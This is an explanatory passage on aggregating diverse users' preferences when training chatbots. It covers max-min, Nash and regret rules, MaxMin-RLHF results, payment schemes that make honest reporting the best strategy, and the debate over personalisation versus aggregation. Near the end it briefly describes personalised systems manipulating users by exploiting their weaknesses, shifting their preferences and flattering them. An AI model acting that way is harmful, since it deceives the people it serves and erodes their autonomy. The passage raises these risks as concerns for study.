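A max-min rule picks the option that is best for whoever is worst off. It picks the picture at first and the article after the change, although both users behave as before. The Nash rule, which multiplies users' rewards, also switches. The product is 2 for the picture and 0 for the article at first, then 5 for the picture and 6 for the article. The picture's average reward is half a unit higher than the article's both times.

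Shirali and colleagues prove that this problem is general. Suppose a rule scores each option using only the users' rewards for that option. If the ranking must stay the same whatever constant we add to each user's rewards, then under mild conditions the rule must rank options by a weighted sum of those rewards. This is because the ranking can depend only on how much each user gains or loses by moving from one option to another. Moving from A to B and then from B to C must also have the same total effect as moving straight from A to C, and only weighted sums meet this requirement.

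Equal weights are the natural choice, and Shirali and colleagues think unequal ones need a strong justification. They accept that a policymaker might give more weight to disadvantaged people, and call the choice of rule a social and policy question. The average is also attractive when a system doesn't know who it is dealing with, because it is the expected reward of the next user.

Averaging users' rewards requires putting them in a common unit, but choices don't reveal whose preferences are stronger. Max-min requires a common zero as well as a common unit.

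### Protecting the worst-off group

An average can still sacrifice a small group. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, therefore argue for max-min. They begin with a theorem about ordinary RLHF, which compares a chatbot trained on a single reward function with one trained only for group u. The group's loss is at least a positive constant times

Σ_k η(k) · TV(p_u, p_k)

Here η(k) is group k's share of the population, and TV is the total variation distance between two groups' choice probabilities. For a single question with two possible answers, TV is the difference in how often the two groups choose the first answer. A small group with unusual preferences therefore has a large minimum loss.

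The formula in the first version of the paper fails for some populations with three or more groups. Suppose three equal groups choose the first answer 90%, 50% and 10% of the time. The pooled share is 50%, so the single reward function suits the middle group perfectly, yet the formula gives that group a loss. With two groups that disagree, the pooled share always lies between theirs, so it matches neither. If two groups want opposite things, no single policy can fully satisfy both. The theorem is a reason to doubt that one reward function can represent everyone, but it doesn't establish who should compromise.

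The method that Chakraborty and colleagues propose works as follows:

1. Find hidden types with EM, assigning each person entirely to the type whose reward function best explains their choices.
2. Compute the expected reward of each type under the present chatbot.
3. Train the chatbot a little further on the reward function of the type with the lowest expected reward, with a penalty for moving far from the original chatbot.
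4. Repeat steps 2 and 3.

In a small test with GPT-2, 80% of simulated users wanted film reviews to be positive and 20% wanted them to be short. Ordinary RLHF produced positive but long reviews, while max-min training produced reviews that were positive and short. This conflict was easy to resolve because each group was indifferent to what the other wanted.

The main test used a larger model, Tulu2-7B, and three datasets, each with two groups of users simulated by GPT-4. The method assigned every user to the correct group after four rounds of EM. GPT-4 then judged how often each group would prefer the trained chatbot's answers to those of the original Tulu2-7B. The table shows the results averaged over the three datasets.

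| Training | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Max-min | 56.6% | 57.2% |
| Pooled, equal groups | 55.2% | 52.9% |
| Pooled, first group twice as large | 56.3% | 48.2% |
| Pooled, first group ten times as large | 55.0% | 45.4% |

Max-min training beats pooled training on the most unequal mix of groups by about 12 points for the minority, without making the majority worse off. However, the max-min chatbot seems to have learned from equal numbers of both groups, so the fairer comparison is with pooled training on equal groups, where the gains are about 4 points and 1 point. Each result for a single dataset also comes from only 50 prompts, so its standard error is about 7 points.

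The method finds the worst-off type by comparing the types' fitted rewards. But preference comparisons don't determine the constant added to each type's reward, so which type counts as worst off may depend on where the fit put each type's zero. Chakraborty and colleagues avoid this problem in a delivery-robot example by setting the zero by hand. Each group gets a positive reward if the robot visits it and 0 if it doesn't, so max-min makes the robot visit both.

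### Choosing a zero

The example suggests that one could reply to Shirali and colleagues by giving a reference option the same reward for everyone. The reference could be each user's least favourite option. Park and colleagues note that a version of the Nash rule subtracts each user's lowest reward before multiplying, which cancels any constant added to all of that user's rewards. They also assume a common lower bound on everyone's rewards when they prove that combining people's rewards can be equivalent to combining their choice probabilities.

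Another candidate for the zero point is each user's favourite option. Chidambaram and colleagues in effect choose this with their min-max regret rule. A user type's regret is the reward it loses by using the shared chatbot instead of one of its own. The rule combines the types' chatbots so that the largest regret is as small as possible. Adding a constant to all of a type's rewards doesn't change its regret, because regret is a difference between two of those rewards. With a fixed list of options, minimising the largest regret is the same as applying max-min after setting the reward of each user's favourite to zero.

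These choices can lead to very different systems. Suppose the search engine has to serve both the child and the adult from the first example, and can show the picture on some visits and the article on others.

| Rule | Share of visits with the picture |
|---|---|
| Average | 100% |
| Max-min, each user's favourite set to 0 (min-max regret) | 67% |
| Max-min, each user's least favourite set to 0 | 33% |
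| Max-min, child's rewards raised by 3 as in the first table | 0% |

Maximising the average reward always favours the child, who gains twice as much from each picture as the adult does from each article. If each user's least favourite option is worth zero, max-min shows the picture on only a third of visits, which gives both users the same average reward.

A reference option makes the numbers comparable only if we assume that everyone is equally well off with it. In the Pell Grant example, answers that leave out the grant might be the worst option for a low-income student, and answers that dwell on it might be the worst for a high-income one. Setting both to zero treats being unable to pay for college as no worse than reading something irrelevant. This assumption can't be tested against the data, and neither can the economists' convention that stopping has a reward of zero. It is still better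 to make the judgement openly than to let the fitting procedure make it arbitrarily.

An option's regret also depends on which other options are available. If the search engine can show only one result, the largest regret is 1 for the picture and 2 for the article, so minimizing the largest regret selects the picture. Suppose we add a research paper that the adult prefers to the article by 3 units and the child likes 10 units less than the article. The largest regret becomes 4 for the picture, 3 for the article and 12 for the paper. The rule therefore switches to the article because of a paper it will never show. The theorem by Shirali and colleagues doesn't exclude this rule, because it covers only rules that score each option separately. But because the rule scores options relative to each other, adding an option can change its choice even when that option isn't chosen.

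### Why one policy still needs individual rewards

Training a chatbot for the average user directly on people's comparisons, without fitting any reward functions, would save developers a lot of work. But if there are more than three types of user, such a method can't be both consistent (finding the best policy given unlimited data) and sample-efficient (making good use of the labels). As described earlier, a consistent method must then discard every comparison on which the types disagree.

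Shirali and colleagues tested a consistent method on Llama-3-8B with three simulated types of user, one preferring long texts, one short and one medium-length. Direct training on ordinary anonymous labels ranked 67.4% of test pairs in the same order as the true average reward, compared with 71.7% for the consistent method. When they trained reward models instead, the figures were 89.6% and 93.9%. But for each pair of answers, they kept drawing new labels from the three types until all three agreed, so the results don't reflect the method's main drawback, which is the number of labels it needs. If each type were equally likely to choose either answer, reaching agreement on a pair would take 12 labels on average.

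Shirali and colleagues conclude that achieving both goals requires individual reward models. The developer fits a reward function for each type of user, averages them, uses the average to relabel the comparisons, and trains the chatbot on the new labels. This requires extra training and storage, and it works only if the developer can identify each type's rewards from the data. A company that wants one chatbot for everybody therefore needs much the same information about how its users differ as a company that wants to personalise.

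### Why users might misreport

A user who lies to a personalised system mostly distorts their own results. But when a developer combines people's stated preferences, a user can gain by exaggerating. In an example by Park and colleagues, people state their opinions of two answers as probabilities. One person gives the first answer 60%, and everybody else gives it 20%. An egalitarian rule takes the lowest probability that anyone gave each answer, here 20% and 40%, and rescales them to add up to 100%, so the first answer gets 33%. If the dissenter instead claims to favour it by 87% to 13%, the lowest probabilities are 20% and 13%, and the first answer gets 60%, which is what the dissenter wanted.

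This manipulation works however many other people take part, because the rule depends on whoever likes an answer least. A simple average is harder to manipulate. With ten people, the result would be 24% if everyone reported honestly, and the dissenter could raise it only to 28% by claiming 100%.

People can exaggerate in two-way comparisons too. If someone prefers an answer by 1 unit and chooses honestly, they pick it 73% of the time. If they pick it 99% of the time instead, it looks 4.6 units better, and they gain more influence over the average. Users give up more to mislead a system that learns from logs, because they have to open pages they don't want or drive routes they don't like.

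Park and colleagues propose to charge people for the effect of their answers on others. The combined opinion P̄ is the one with the smallest total distance from everyone's reported opinions P_j. Person i then pays

c_i = Σ_{j≠i} d(P_j, P̄) − min_q Σ_{j≠i} d(P_j, q)

where d measures distance. The first sum is how far the result is from what the others reported. The second is how close it could have been if person i had not taken part. The payment makes person i care about the total distance for the whole group, which the rule already minimises when everyone tells the truth. Honesty is therefore the best strategy, whatever the others report.

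For example, let d be the squared difference in percentage points, which makes P̄ the average. An honest dissenter among ten people is 36 points from the result and moves it 4 points away from the other nine, for a total loss of 36² + 9 × 4² = 1,440. If the dissenter claims 100% instead, the result is 4 points closer but the payment rises, and the total loss is 32² + 9 × 8² = 1,600.

The guarantee depends on measuring everyone's dissatisfaction in the same unit as the payment, so it also requires a way to compare dissatisfaction between people. Park and colleagues suggest that a government could impose the charges through taxes, or a company could build them into what it pays annotators. Their experiments don't test whether real people would answer honestly under these charges.

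Another approach is to train a neural network to combine people's reports and penalise it whenever someone could gain by lying. An and Du (2026) warn in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* that this can fail in auctions, where researchers have used it most. Training has to search for profitable lies, and if it misses some, the network will seem safe even though bidders could still gain by lying.

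### Personalise or aggregate?

A company that can tell its users apart can use more than one policy. Gârbacea (2026) argues that it should, in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, a position paper at the ICML machine learning conference. If 60% of annotators prefer direct answers and 40% prefer careful caveats, a chatbot trained on pooled preferences will be direct with everyone. With three independent 60–40 splits, only 22% of users are in the majority on all three, so the other 78% get at least one behaviour they don't prefer.

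Gârbacea describes personalisation as a Pareto improvement, meaning that it helps users with minority preferences without making anyone else worse off. The paper cites gains of 15% to 30% on LaMP, a benchmark for personalised language models. The results with real people in the previous section were less encouraging. Gârbacea answers the objection that present chatbots are good enough by saying that satisfied users have no personalised system to compare them with. Participants in PRISM-X could make that comparison, and they rated the personalised system only slightly above the pooled chatbot.

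The strongest arguments for limiting personalisation concern how it may harm people even when it works. A system with information about someone's values and weaknesses can choose the arguments most likely to persuade them. It can also shift their preferences gradually and then satisfy the preferences it has created. A system that learns from behaviour is especially prone to this, because the recorded behaviour will look like that of a contented user. Even without manipulation, people who always get what they like now may miss experiences that would have changed their minds.

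Other arguments concern society as a whole. If everyone gets their own version of events, people share fewer facts on which to base public debate. Regulators can test one chatbot more easily than a billion variants. Personal profiles also carry the privacy risks described earlier, and could reveal a user's health or political views. The measured effects on safety are less clear, since Dong and colleagues found larger safety losses with pooled reward models than with personal ones.

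Gârbacea takes these risks seriously but considers them manageable, and proposes "bounded personalization" with three categories:

- Developers can freely personalise style, tone, length, format and the level of expertise.
- Sensitive or value-laden topics, emotional situations and vulnerable users require safeguards, such as letting users see and correct what the system has inferred about them.
- Factual accuracy, safety-critical information and the treatment of content that could harm others must be the same for everyone.

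The dividing line is whether an answer mainly affects the user or also affects other people. This is a sensible starting point, but it misses some risks. Flattery is a matter of tone, and users in PRISM-X rated flattering answers higher. A chatbot can also mislead users by telling each of them only the true facts they like to hear.

Aggregation isn't neutral either. Gârbacea cites a study in which, among people who used language models extensively, the number of essays that took no side on contested questions rose by nearly 70%. Gârbacea takes this as a sign that pooled training suppresses diverse views, though other features of the models could have the same effect.

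The two sides are closer than the paper's title suggests, because bounded personalisation still needs common rules. People also disagree about what is harmful, so somebody has to combine their views to set the bounds. Gârbacea suggests doing this through open deliberation whose results people can contest, much as legal systems make rules for people with different values. Usage logs would be a poor substitute, because the people harmed by an answer are often not the ones who asked for it, and the logs don't record their preferences.
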